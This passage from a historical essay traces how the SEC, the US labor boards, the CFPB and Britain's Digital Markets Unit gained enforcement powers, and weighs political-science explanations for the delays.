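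Landis made less use of his powers over the New York Stock Exchange. Time's *Intellectual on the Spot* says he let Wall Street "regulate itself", which left the exchange under the control of a group led by its former president, Richard Whitney. William O. Douglas, who succeeded Landis in 1937, wanted the exchange to stop running itself like a private club. His talks with the exchange collapsed that November, according to *William O. Douglas and the Growing Power of the SEC*, an online history by the private SEC Historical Society. In January 1938 Douglas announced that the commission would regulate the market with or without an agreement. Two weeks later the commission restricted short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back more cheaply.

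On 27 January a committee of the exchange proposed a paid president, a larger professional staff and more democratic rules. In March the exchange expelled Whitney for embezzlement and adopted a new constitution within hours. He pleaded guilty and went to Sing Sing prison. Douglas told Time that he had already won before the scandal, which is often credited with the reform. The dates mostly support him, because the exchange had endorsed the committee's plan before the thefts came to light. But Whitney was still organizing opposition to the plan, so his disgrace probably made it easier to carry out. The commission had been able to rewrite the exchange's rules since October 1934, but the exchange did not reorganize until a commission chairman threatened to use that power.

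The commission's largest early job was to break up the electricity and gas groups. Each group was headed by a holding company, which controlled other companies by owning their shares. By 1932, three groups controlled nearly half of the country's electricity generation. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of August 1935 required holding companies to register with the commission, and required the commission to limit each one to a single connected regional system. The industry called this limit the "death sentence". According to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*, more than a hundred companies sued in thirteen federal courts to block the law.

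Landis chose one opponent, Electric Bond and Share, for a test case, and the commission defended only the registration requirement. It also slowed the case, hoping that at least one of the four justices most hostile to such laws would retire. Two had retired by March 1938, when the Supreme Court upheld the requirement with one dissent. The delay gave the commission a friendlier court, whereas court delays in the railroad commission's cases had left shippers paying high prices for years.

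The utilities kept their scattered companies in the meantime. The commission first invited them to propose their own breakup plans, but most used the plans to argue for keeping what they had. The commission began formal proceedings in 1940, and the Supreme Court upheld the breakup power in 1946. In a preliminary paper, *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance*, Pérez-González (2014) finds that 86% of local operating companies belonged to a holding company in 1935 but only 41% in 1955. The law probably caused much of this change. Companies were about three times as likely to become independent if three-quarters of their group lay more than 500 miles from its parent as they were if only a quarter did.

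The commission reorganized an entire industry without fining anyone. Even so, it took about seventeen years to finish the job.

### Jones withdraws his filing

The commission lost its first case in the Supreme Court. In May 1935 J. Edward Jones filed a statement so that he could sell certificates in a royalty trust. On the nineteenth day the commission notified him that the statement appeared to contain falsehoods, and it later subpoenaed him and his books. Jones withdrew the statement and refused to testify.

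In *Jones v. Securities & Exchange Commission* (1936), six Supreme Court justices sided with Jones. Justice George Sutherland reasoned that Jones should be able to withdraw his filing, just as a person who files a lawsuit can normally drop it. Nobody had bought a certificate, so no investor could lose money. The commission's lawyers warned that a dishonest seller could file a vague statement, withdraw it when an examiner spotted the problem, and keep trying until one got through. They also conceded that Jones's withdrawal achieved everything a stop order would have. Sutherland called the commission's conduct arbitrary and warned that government by the will of officials becomes autocracy. According to the SEC Historical Society, Justice Benjamin Cardozo replied in dissent that recklessness and deceit "do not automatically excuse themselves by notice of repentance".

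The ruling harmed the commission less than it seemed to, because it protected only people who withdrew before they had sold anything, and most companies filed because they wanted to sell. Sutherland also helped the commission by holding that a statement it had challenged could not take effect until the hearing was over, so a company that sold in the meantime did so at its own risk. The Court did not say whether the 1933 law was constitutional, which was probably more worrying, at least until the justices upheld the similar registration rule for utilities in 1938. In *Columbia General Investment Corporation v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1959), reproduced by OpenJurist, a federal court of appeals acknowledged doubts about whether *Jones* was still good law but did not settle the question.

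### A shrinking staff

A lack of funding hindered the commission more than the courts did. It moved to Philadelphia in 1942 to make room for wartime agencies in Washington, and its staff shrank for more than a decade. *Evaluating the Mission* (Atkins and Bondi, 2008) collects the figures below, partly from Joel Seligman's history of the commission.

| Date | Staff | Enforcement work |
|---|---|---|
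| 1942–44 | 1,700 (1942) | Permanent injunctions against 1,057 firms and people since 1934 |
| 1948 | 1,150 | |
| 1950s | 666 (1955) | About 50 cases from Washington in the whole decade |
| 1960s | | About 40 cases a year from Washington |
| 1971 | 40 lawyers in the main enforcement group | |
| 1992 | 781 in the Division of Enforcement | |
| 2008 | About 3,500, of whom about 1,100 worked in enforcement | |

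The commission's regional offices handled most enforcement from about 1936 until 1972, so the Washington office's five cases a year in the 1950s understate how active the commission was. Atkins and Bondi report that the total number of cases held steady through the war and the budget cuts that followed. A regional office could presumably deal with a local swindler more easily than with a national company with records and lawyers in several states.

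The early commission was therefore weak only in some areas. It had real power over exchanges, brokers and anyone who wanted to sell new securities, and its powers over those firms probably became effective around 1938, less than four years after its founding. It had much less power over a company that had already raised its money and then lied about its profits. An injunction made a second offense risky, but the first had few consequences for the company unless prosecutors pursued the case.

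### Settlements under Sporkin

A large investigation of the American Stock Exchange, a smaller competitor of the New York exchange, led the Washington office to take on more cases from the late 1950s. In August 1972 the commission's chairman, William Casey, moved the enforcement staff of several divisions into a single Division of Enforcement. The SEC Historical Society's *The Enforcement Division* names Irving Pollack as the division's first head and Stanley Sporkin as his deputy. Sporkin ran the division from 1974 to 1981.

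The reorganization added no legal powers, but the new division used its existing powers more effectively, mainly by settling cases. A company could accept an injunction without a trial and without admitting that it had broken the law. The settlement might also require it to appoint independent directors or pay outside lawyers to investigate its own management, which a fine could not have done. Once a judge had approved the injunction, the company risked punishment for contempt if it broke the law again.

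In the mid-1970s, Sporkin's staff encouraged companies to investigate and disclose their own bribes and secret political payments. More than 400 did so, and in 1977 Congress banned the bribery of foreign officials. The Federal Bar Association (2020) quotes Sporkin as saying that critics had often accused his program of "hurting American business".

Companies settled partly because they feared publicity, and some commissioners worried that the staff took advantage of this. One commissioner, Sydney Herlong, said the staff would sometimes "beat people over the head for a consent decree". In 1970 the commission barred its lawyers from negotiating a settlement before the commissioners approved a case. Arthur Mathews, a former enforcement lawyer at the commission, argued in 1972 that the rule had backfired, because companies that wanted to settle now faced public charges first. A committee of outside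 lawyers thought frank early talks would encourage settlements, and it also recommended dropping the rule. The commission kept the rule but adopted the committee's proposal to let people answer the staff's accusations in writing before the commission decided whether to charge them. Firms still submit these written answers today.

Courts also began to make wrongdoers give up their profits, a remedy called disgorgement, in the 1970s, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). The 1934 Act did not mention disgorgement, and judges at first relied on their general authority to order remedies beyond injunctions against future violations. The Federal Trade Commission lost a similar power in 2021 because its statute mentioned only injunctions, but the securities commission kept its power because Congress had by then written broader remedies into the securities laws.

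In June 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously in *Sripetch v. SEC* that the commission can recover illegal profits without proving that investors lost money, as Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) explain in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately to ask whether defendants in such cases now have a right to a jury. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Bolsters SEC's Power to Recoup Illegal Gains* (2026) puts the commission's disgorgement orders at more than $6 billion in fiscal 2024 and almost $11 billion in fiscal 2025.

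### Congress adds fines

Disgorgement is a weak deterrent because it only returns a wrongdoer to where he started. Suppose an executive makes $100,000 by trading on secret information about his company. He gives the money back if he is caught and keeps it if he isn't. The commission made this argument to Congress in 1982. The Insider Trading Sanctions Act of August 1984 let courts add a civil penalty of up to three times the profit, so the executive could now have to pay $400,000 in all.

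The commission did not want this power for other offenses. In February 1984 its staff reviewed the available remedies at Congress's request and found no serious need for more, except against insider trading. They thought fines would bring only marginal benefits and might make judges less willing to grant injunctions, because courts regarded the securities laws as a way to repair harm rather than to punish. Prosecutors could seek punishment in the worst cases. Congress had left the commission without fines for fifty years, but by this point legislators were not refusing powers that the commission wanted.

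The SEC changed its mind within five years. Insider-trading scandals involving Ivan Boesky and other Wall Street figures dominated the financial news in the mid-1980s, and in 1987 a private commission on accounting fraud recommended fines and cease-and-desist orders. Congress then asked the SEC whether it needed broader penalties, and the agency said it did.

The result was the Securities Enforcement Remedies and Penny Stock Reform Act of 1990, which the U.S. Congress passed that October. A federal judge could now fine a company up to $50,000 for each violation, $250,000 if the violation involved fraud or reckless disregard of the rules, and $500,000 if it also caused or risked substantial losses to others. If the company had gained more than the relevant limit from the violation, the judge could fine it up to the amount of its gain.

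The commission could also order anyone who broke the securities laws to stop and to hand over their profits. Each day that someone disobeyed an order could count as a separate offense in a suit for penalties. In its own hearings, the commission could fine only brokers, investment advisers and similar firms that it regulated directly. Congress wanted a judge to decide whether to fine other companies, partly because it worried that the commission would otherwise favor its own hearings over the courts.

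### The price of false accounts in 1965, 1985 and 1995

Suppose a manufacturer called Marlow Pumps files three false annual reports. Because of one of them, it sells new shares to the public for $4 million more than they are worth, and the buyers lose that money when the truth comes out. The table shows the most that Marlow could have lost in a civil suit by the commission, ignoring interest and legal costs.

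| Year | Repayment of profits | Civil penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Not yet an established remedy | None | $0 |
| 1985 | $4 million | None | $4 million |
| 1995 | $4 million | Up to $5 million | $9 million |

The 1984 law makes no difference to Marlow because it covered only insider trading. In 1995 the maximum penalty is $4 million for the report that produced the gain and $500,000 for each of the other two. If Marlow thinks it has an even chance of being caught, it can expect to net $4 million in 1965 and $2 million in 1985, and to lose $500,000 in 1995.

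Prosecutors could also seek criminal fines. For three convictions, the 1934 Act, as amended, capped the total at $30,000 in 1965, $300,000 in 1985 and $7.5 million in 1995, though general sentencing laws could raise the later figures. Investors could sue too, and in 1965 Marlow might have feared their lawsuits more than anything the commission could do.

In practice, Marlow would probably not have paid the $5 million penalty in 1995 either. Atkins and Bondi count only four cases between the 1990 law and April 2002 in which the commission fined a company for this kind of fraud, and those fines totaled less than $5 million. Then Xerox paid $10 million, and over the next six years about sixty companies together paid billions of dollars. The commission had used its new powers much more freely against the firms it regulated directly. In 1992, for example, the investment bank Salomon Brothers agreed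 to pay $290 million to settle with the commission and the Justice Department.

The commission held back because a company's shareholders ultimately pay its fines. Many of Marlow's shareholders in 1995 would have bought their shares at the inflated price, so a fine would cost them money a second time. The commission had told Congress that fining the executives responsible would usually be fairer. Atkins, who was a commissioner when he and Bondi wrote their review, was a prominent critic of large corporate penalties. The objection is serious, but it doesn't rule out fining companies, because directors who expect a fine have more reason to check the accounts.

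### Fines without a jury, 2010–2026

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress gave the commission a power it had withheld in 1990. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, excerpted in the University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Section 929P*, let the commission impose civil penalties on any person in a cease-and-desist proceeding. It could then fine a company like Marlow without first going to court.

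George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, challenged this procedure in court, but judges made him go through the commission's hearing first. An administrative law judge found that Jarkesy and his firm had committed securities fraud, and the commission ordered them to pay $300,000. In June 2024 the Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026), the justices relied mainly on the penalty's purpose, which was to punish rather than to compensate for losses. They also found that the charge closely resembled the fraud cases that courts had traditionally tried.

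*Jarkesy* took away a convenient procedure, but the commission can still seek the same fines in federal court, as it has since 1990. A firm that settles can also give up its right to a jury. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for February 2026* (2026) describes a case in which the commission itself still imposed a civil penalty on Madison Capital, an investment adviser, for fraud based on negligence.

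The commission has continued to use its own hearings for other punishments. In January 2026 a district judge let it seek lifetime industry bans against two investment advisers, Michael and David Sztrom. According to DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026), the judge read *Jarkesy* as limiting civil penalties but not bans. Commissioner Mark Uyeda had proposed a similar division in 2025, in which in-house judges would handle cease-and-desist orders and bans but have less authority over money (Vedder Price, 2025).

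The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi has read *Jarkesy* more broadly. In March 2026 it held that the Federal Trade Commission could not use its own hearing even to order the software company Intuit to stop deceptive advertising, because the claim resembled traditional fraud. The government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. If the appeals court applied the same reasoning to securities fraud, the securities commission could lose its 1990 cease-and-desist power in many contested cases in those states and would have to ask a judge for an injunction, as it did in 1934.

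Atkins returned to the commission as chairman in April 2025. The commission brought 313 stand-alone cases in fiscal 2025, 27% fewer than the year before and the fewest in ten years (Covington, 2025). The commission says its earlier leaders misused resources to chase headlines and increase their case counts. Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group that favors stricter financial regulation, rejects this explanation and argues that vigorous enforcement has always been central to the commission's work. The case count alone cannot settle the argument, because the value of disgorgement orders rose in the same year, and a few very large cases can account for most of that value.

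## Why some agencies gained powers sooner than others

The railroad and trade commissions each operated for more than two decades before they could issue orders that firms had to obey. A labor board and a consumer finance bureau in the United States and a digital markets regulator in Britain got their main powers after between one and a half and four years. These shorter gaps help test the several explanations that historians, economists and political scientists have offered for such delays.

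### The labor boards, 1933–1937

The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 let industries write codes on prices and wages, and its Section 7(a) gave workers under those codes the right to organize. Many employers still refused to deal with unions, and strikes spread. In August 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Labor Board, chaired by Senator Robert Wagner of New York, to settle the strikes.

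The board could mediate and, from early 1934, run elections in which workers chose a union. If an employer ignored it, the only sanction was the loss of the Blue Eagle, a badge for firms that followed the codes. According to the present-day National Labor Relations Board's agency history, only four employers had lost the badge over Section 7(a) by June 1934. The board nevertheless settled 1,019 strikes and averted 498 others, presumably because many employers wanted a settlement too. It did worse with firms that resisted. Rexford Tugwell, an official in Roosevelt's administration, recalled that Weirton Steel, Budd Manufacturing and Ford either refused to comply or used company unions to avoid real bargaining (reprinted in Spartacus Educational's *National Labor Relations Act*).

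In February 1934 Wagner proposed a permanent board that could issue cease-and-desist orders. Congress instead passed a short resolution that let the president set up another board under the Recovery Act. SNAC's *United States. First National Labor Relations Board*, an archival catalog entry, dates the new board to 29 June 1934. It had no more power to enforce Section 7(a) than the first one, and it lasted eleven months, until the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act on 27 May 1935.

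The Senate had already passed Wagner's next bill. The NLRB's *1935 passage of the Wagner Act* recounts that he had started revising his proposal the previous fall to solve the enforcement problem both boards had faced. Roosevelt signed the Wagner Act on 5 July 1935. The new board could order an employer to stop an unfair practice, rehire workers it had fired for joining a union, and pay their lost wages. As with the trade commission's early orders, an employer could ignore the order until a court of appeals enforced it. But lost wages could now add up during the delay, so an employer that fought for two years over a worker who earned $25 a week could owe him up to $2,600.

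Many employers fought the National Labor Relations Act. In September 1935 the American Liberty League, a group opposed to Roosevelt's policies, published a brief that called the Act unconstitutional and advised employers to disregard it, according to the National Labor Relations Board. Some district judges blocked the board's hearings. When the board ordered the steel company Jones & Laughlin to rehire ten union members, a court of appeals refused to enforce the order because it thought Congress could not regulate labor relations in manufacturing. The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 12 April 1937, by five votes to four.

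The NLRB's *1935 Enforcement of the Wagner Act* reports that the board's caseload then rose by 1,000 percent and that Congress paid for more staff. Evidently many workers had seen little point in complaining to a board whose orders might be void.

### A bureau without a director

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau on 21 July 2010, after the financial crisis, to police mortgages, credit cards and other consumer loans. The law gave it almost all the powers the early commissions had lacked, including the power to write rules, examine firms' books, demand documents, issue cease-and-desist orders and seek civil penalties. It had to wait a year for most of the powers it took over from older regulators.

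The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau needed a director to use most of its new powers. In January 2011 the inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve concluded that, until the Senate confirmed one, the Treasury secretary could use the bureau's inherited powers but not most of the new ones. In the fall of 2011 the bureau could therefore examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets, but not payday lenders.

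In May 2011, 44 Republican senators said they would block any nominee for director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until Congress replaced the director with a board and took control of the bureau's budget. In December the Senate voted 53 to 45 to move ahead with Richard Cordray's nomination, seven short of the 60 votes he needed. On 4 January 2012 President Barack Obama appointed him without Senate approval, using the president's power to fill vacancies during a recess. The bureau began supervising lenders other than banks the next day. In July it announced its first enforcement action, in which Capital One agreed to refund about $140 million to customers and pay the bureau a $25 million penalty.

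Obama appointed three members of the labor board on the same day as Cordray. In 2014 the Supreme Court held those three appointments invalid because the Senate had not really been in recess. The Senate had already confirmed Cordray in July 2013, and he had formally reapproved his earlier decisions. If his first appointment was invalid for the same reason, the bureau's gap lasted three years rather than one and a half.

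In 2026 the bureau still has these legal powers but far fewer people to use them. It had 1,758 employees in 2024 and 1,174 in spring 2026, and the Trump administration wants to keep 556 (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The plan would cut the supervision staff from 350 to 77 and the enforcement staff from 137 to 50, according to a breakdown on Mondaq, a legal news site. In June an appeals court refused to let the cuts begin immediately (Cai, 2026, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans*).

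*Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2026), a report by the bureau's inspector general, measured how those actions affected the bureau's work. The bureau completed 200 examinations in 2024 and planned 64 for 2026, with the first starting in May. Between February 2025 and January 2026 it opened two investigations, and it dropped 18 lawsuits. Its current leaders regard most of those lawsuits as overreach by the previous director.

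The bureau's funding and leadership are also uncertain. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum it can draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half. The acting director later refused to request any funding, and a federal judge in Oregon ruled that refusal unlawful on 25 September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). The bureau has had only acting directors since January 2025. A Senate committee approved a nominee for permanent director in September by 13 votes to 11, along party lines, according to Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson’s Nomination To Lead CFPB* (2026).

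### A regulator in shadow form

Britain's Digital Markets Unit opened on 7 April 2021 inside the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national competition regulator. An expert panel had recommended such a unit in March 2019, and a CMA taskforce did so again in December 2020, according to a timeline by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The unit's job was to stop platforms such as Google and Facebook from using their dominance to crowd out competitors. It started in "shadow" form, without statutory powers, although the UK government's *New watchdog to boost online competition launches* called it a tough new regulator. Its terms of reference show that the government had not yet settled the unit's final form or function.

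Ministers had promised legislation as soon as Parliament had time. Parallel Parliament's *Digital Regulation* (2022) records a House of Lords debate in July 2022 in which the opening speaker complained that the legislation had still not appeared. That October a House of Commons committee called the prospect of a law in that session "very remote", according to Scottish Legal News' *UK consumers ‘at risk’ of predatory practices*. The CMA still had its ordinary competition powers, and a Lords committee pressed it to use them in the meantime (WiredGov, *Lords Committee welcomes CMA commitment to tackling digital competition*). The government introduced a bill in April 2023. It became law in May 2024, and the powers took effect on 1 January 2025.

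The CMA must first decide whether a firm has "strategic market status", which means entrenched market power and a strategic position in a particular digital activity. It has nine months to decide (CMA, 2025). It can then consult on and impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that firm. A firm that breaks one can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The CMA opened its first investigation, into Google search, on 14 January 2025, according to the law firm TLT's *CMA kicks off its digital markets powers with SMS investigation* (2025). In October it gave Google strategic market status, which did not by itself require the company to do anything (CMA, 2025). The first conduct requirement followed on 3 June 2026, and the CMA gave Google nine months to comply fully. It lets publishers keep their content out of Google's AI search features. Google must also give publishers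 detailed figures on how users engage with their content in those features (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026).

Two weeks later the CMA imposed two more requirements. Google must rank unpaid results by objective criteria (CMA, *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement*, 2026) and help users move their search data to other companies (CMA, *Google search data portability conduct requirement*, 2026). A fourth requirement, on how Google presents choices to users, was still a proposal in November, according to News Anyway's *CMA weighs responses on Google search choice screens* (2026).

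The CMA has also designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms. In June 2026 it proposed that Google let app developers tell customers about other ways to pay. Google had announced new terms on this six days earlier, according to News Anyway's *CMA adds Katie Kapernaros to Google mobile subcommittee, replacing Martin Coleman* (2026). The CMA may get some of what it wants before it imposes a rule. Its next decision on a new firm concerns Microsoft's business software and is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

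| Step | Labor boards | Consumer bureau | Digital Markets Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | August 1933 | July 2010 | April 2021 |
| Legislature grants the missing powers | July 1935 (1 year 11 months) | At founding | May 2024 (3 years 1 month) |
| Agency can use them | July 1935 (1 year 11 months) | January 2012 (1 year 5 months) | January 2025 (3 years 8 months) |
| First binding order or rule under them | December 1935 (2 years 4 months) | July 2012 (about 2 years) | June 2026 (5 years 1 month) |
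| Supreme Court leaves the powers in place | April 1937 (3 years 8 months) | June 2020 (9 years 11 months) | – |

The late date of the consumer bureau's ruling, shown in the last row, matters little because the bureau had already been using its powers against lenders for years. The labor board needed its ruling much more because employers were openly defying the board.

### Postponing the hard choice

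In the 1980s the political scientist Morris Fiorina asked why legislators create agencies when they could write precise rules and leave enforcement to the courts. Congress had faced that choice when it considered the Reagan and Cullom railroad bills. Fiorina argued that a precise rule makes it obvious who will lose. A congressman with both shippers and railroads in his district would anger one side by voting for it. If he votes for an agency with a vague mandate, he gets credit for acting and can blame the agency for its decisions. Legislators who disagree about what the agency should do can even vote for it together, each hoping it will do what he wants.

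Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) gave more attention to the losing side. An American bill has to survive so many votes that its opponents can usually win concessions in return for letting it pass. They ask for vague powers, slow procedures and easy appeals, which will make the agency work badly. The agency's supporters add their own restrictions because they fear their opponents will run it one day. Moe concluded that nobody designs American agencies to be effective.

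If Fiorina and Moe are right, the founding law should leave the disputed power vague or omit it, and Congress should grant that power when the balance of votes shifts. The Senate's evasion on court review in 1906 fits, as does Congress's decision to leave "unfair methods of competition" undefined in 1914. The labor boards also fit, since Congress passed a weaker resolution in 1934 instead of Wagner's first bill, Democrats gained seats in both houses that November, and a tougher bill became law eight months later.

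Congress postponed much less when it created the consumer bureau. The bureau's supporters gave it a single director with a five-year term, and money from the Federal Reserve that later Congresses could not cut in their annual budgets. Moe would see this as protection against future opponents. But having a single director also made the bureau's new powers depend on one appointment, which a minority of senators could block without repealing any of the law.

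This explanation fails in the British case. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued in 1994 that a British government with a majority doesn't have to bargain with its opponents, so it can build an effective agency if it wants one. Boris Johnson's government won a majority of 80 in 2019 and promised the powers, but the unit still waited more than three years for a statute. A crowded parliamentary timetable and two changes of prime minister in 2022 probably explain the delay better than any bargain over the unit's design. Fiorina's point about credit still holds, since ministers announced a tough regulator years before it could impose anything.

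The explanation also doesn't account for the securities commission's power to impose fines, because in 1984 the commission's own staff saw no serious need for fines outside insider trading.

### Judges and a new kind of authority

Stephen Skowronek, in *Building a New American State* (1982), described nineteenth-century American government as the work of courts and political parties. Judges were used to settling disputes between firms and their customers, so a commission that did the same took over part of their job. On this view, judges resist a new agency until they come to accept its authority or new judges replace them. The gap should open when an agency tries to use its powers and close with a court ruling.

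The railroad commission's court defeats between 1896 and 1906 are the best evidence that judges delayed agencies' effective powers, followed by the trade commission's defeats in the 1920s. The Wagner Act's first 21 months fit this explanation almost as well. But the 1933 and 1934 labor boards were weak because the president and Congress had given them nothing to enforce, not because of judges.

The prediction fails for the consumer bureau. No court blocked its new powers in 2011. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss the director at will but let the bureau keep its powers, and in 2024 it upheld the bureau's funding. Since 2025 judges have mostly protected the bureau from its own leaders. In Britain there was no statutory power for a court to review until 2025.

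Judges' resistance is also hard to separate from legislators' evasions. Justice Brewer could deny the railroad commission its rate power in 1897 because Congress had not clearly granted it, so Congress was responsible for some of the delay attributed to the courts. One way to distinguish the two is to compare how judges responded to clear statutes. The Supreme Court accepted the new authority that the railroad commission received in 1906 within four years. In 1937 it accepted the labor board's authority by only one vote, although the Wagner Act left little doubt about what Congress wanted. Clear wording seems to shorten the courts' resistance but does not always prevent it.

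### Learning what to ask for

The historian Oliver MacDonagh based his explanation on the regulation of British emigrant ships, which carried poor passengers to North America in crowded and often filthy conditions. Parliament first limited the number of passengers in 1803, but hardly anyone enforced the law. From 1833 the government posted officers at the ports. When the officers found that the law didn't give them what they needed to catch or convict a captain, they told their superiors. Parliament changed the law several times over the next two decades, often on the officers' advice.

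In *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government* (1958), MacDonagh described a general pattern. A scandal leads to a ban, the ban fails, and the government appoints inspectors. The inspectors discover what the law lacks and ask for it. Eventually officials stop expecting any law to be final and ask for discretion to adjust the rules themselves. The historian Jenifer Hart objected in 1965 that this account makes reform look automatic and neglects the people who argued for it. The pattern also assumes that legislators act on inspectors' requests.

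Senator Wagner is a nearly perfect example of learning from failure, because he had chaired the board that failed before he wrote the 1935 Act. The securities commission also reversed its position on fines within five years, after a wave of scandals. At the trade commission, however, Commissioner Victor Murdock recognized by 1919 that it needed civil penalties, but Congress took another 19 years to provide them, a delay that learning doesn't explain.

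Legislators often didn't learn from older agencies when they designed new ones. Congress left the railroad law's daily penalties out of the 1914 Act, and Wagner gave his labor board much the same procedure as the trade commission only three years before Congress replaced the commission's version. Even today, an employer can ignore a labor board order until a court enforces it. Congress did better in 2010, when it gave the consumer bureau a nearly complete set of powers at once.

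The Digital Markets Unit built up expertise in the nearly four years before it gained its powers. The CMA appointed nine technology experts in 2023 and wrote detailed guidance before the powers took effect, which helps to explain how it could open its first investigation within two weeks. But Parliament didn't need that time to learn what the unit lacked, because the two official reports from before its founding had already recommended new powers over the largest platforms.

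### What firms want from a regulator

Gabriel Kolko's revisionist account, *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), covered a single industry. The economist George Stigler made a broader claim in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want by giving politicians votes and money, and use it to keep out competitors and keep prices up.

Firms win these contests because there are few of them and each has a lot at stake. Suppose a rule takes $5 a year from each of 10 million customers and gives $10 million to each of five firms. Few customers will write a letter to save $5, but all five firms will hire lobbyists.

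Stigler's theory predicts that firms wanting protection from competitors will lobby for a regulator strong enough to punish those competitors, which is why railroads supported the 1903 law against rebates. The theory therefore doesn't predict weak regulators, although people often cite it to explain them. Richard Olney, a lawyer, made the case for a weak regulator in 1892, when he told a railroad president to leave a mostly nominal commission alone. His argument implies that firms will defend an agency's existence but oppose giving it new powers. The railroad evidence is divided even on whether the commission helped or hurt shareholders.

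Employers in 1935 followed neither pattern. The National Association of Manufacturers denounced the Wagner Act as unconstitutional, and many firms tried to destroy the new board instead of steering it. Stigler's theory partly fits the unions, an organized group that got the regulator it wanted, but the American Federation of Labor, then the main union federation, soon turned against the board as well.

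Olney's advice fits the consumer bureau in 2011, when its opponents in the Senate asked for a weaker structure rather than abolition. Large banks, however, had at least one reason to want a director instead of further delay, because the bureau's examiners already supervised them but not payday lenders. By 2025 senior officials in the Trump administration were calling for the bureau's abolition, contrary to Olney's advice.

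In Britain, Stigler's theory works better if "industry" includes the platforms' competitors and business customers. News Anyway lists Microsoft, Mozilla, OpenAI and the publisher of the *Guardian* among those that responded to the CMA's latest proposal for Google search. All are well-organized companies with strong views on what Google should have to do. The government also made some concessions to the firms it planned to regulate. In November 2023 it amended its bill to let them challenge the substance of a fine on appeal, not only whether the CMA had acted lawfully. In January 2025, three weeks after the powers began, ministers replaced the CMA's chairman with a former head of Amazon's British business. They may have hoped for a friendlier regulator, but the CMA designated both Google and Apple that October.

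### Bernstein's life cycle

Marver Bernstein framed the problem differently from these explanations, arguing in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that commissions begin vigorous and then decline. In his account, a young commission is eager but inexperienced, and it faces organized, hostile firms. The public loses interest once the law has passed. The commission loses its allies, learns to avoid conflict and eventually protects the industry it oversees.

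Bernstein's argument is a serious challenge to measuring a gap at all. If it is right, an agency could receive its full powers on paper just as it loses the will to use them against firms.

The older commissions didn't follow Bernstein's schedule. The railroad commission refused rate increases most firmly between 1910 and 1917, in its third decade. The securities commission's Washington office brought few cases in the 1950s, when Bernstein was writing, but many more in the 1960s. He seems to have mistaken a low point for the final stage. A commission can recover if it gets new leaders, more money or a scandal to investigate.

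The consumer bureau declined after a vigorous start, but more abruptly than Bernstein described. Its enforcement work nearly stopped within days in February 2025, after a change of president, and a gradual loss of public interest had little to do with it. Still, Bernstein was right that an agency's legal powers and its will to use them can move in opposite directions, and a table of statutes and court rulings does not show changes in will.

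### What ended the waiting

| Agency | What closed the gap | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Labor boards | A replacement statute in 1935 and a ruling in 1937 | Strikes and the elections of 1934 and 1936 |
| Consumer bureau | An appointment in 2012 | A failed Senate vote |
| Digital Markets Unit | A first statute, in force in 2025 | Pressure from parliamentary committees |
| Railroad commission | An amending act in 1906 and a ruling in 1910 | Rising freight rates and Roosevelt's election in 1904 |
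| Trade commission | An amending act in 1938 | The lost weight-loss pill case of 1931 |
| Securities commission (fines) | An amending act in 1990 | Insider-trading scandals |

Disasters often lead to an agency's founding, as the crash of 1929 and the crisis of 2008 did, but scandals rarely explain when agencies gained effective powers. Only the securities commission's power to impose fines clearly followed a scandal that came after its founding. This may be because the public has lost interest by the time an agency's weakness is obvious.

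Elections helped in different ways. Bigger Democratic majorities made the Wagner Act easier to pass. Historians still argue about whether Roosevelt's landslide in November 1936, or his plan in February 1937 to add justices to the Supreme Court, influenced the Court's labor ruling that April. In Britain, the 2024 election set a deadline for the digital markets bill, because the next Parliament would have had to start again if the bill hadn't passed. The prime minister announced the election on 22 May, Parliament passed the bill on 23 May, and it became law on 24 May.

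Replacing the labor boards was quicker than repairing the older commissions. Wagner could write a new law around the problem he had seen, while Congress spent decades amending the trade commission's powers one statute at a time. But letting a weak agency lapse in the hope of a better one is risky. If the Supreme Court had struck down the Recovery Act a year earlier, when Congress had just avoided Wagner's first bill, there might have been no replacement ready.

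### The agencies that never got there

The sample is misleading because all six agencies in the table survived or had a stronger successor. The US Bureau of Corporations, founded in 1903, could investigate companies and report on them but could not order them to do anything. It still lacked that power when the Federal Trade Commission absorbed it in 1915. Britain set up a separate railway commission in 1846, gave it few powers and abolished it in 1851. Counted separately, the first two labor boards are also examples of agencies that never gained effective powers, since both ended without being able to enforce a decision. They look like the start of a quick success only because a stronger board followed them.

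Suppose governments create ten agencies that cannot issue orders. Four gain the power, after 2, 4, 10 and 20 years. Governments abolish three others after three years, and the remaining three still lack the power after thirty years. Someone who studied only the four successes would calculate an average wait of nine years. A legislator deciding whether to create another such agency would learn more from knowing that six of the ten had not gained the power.

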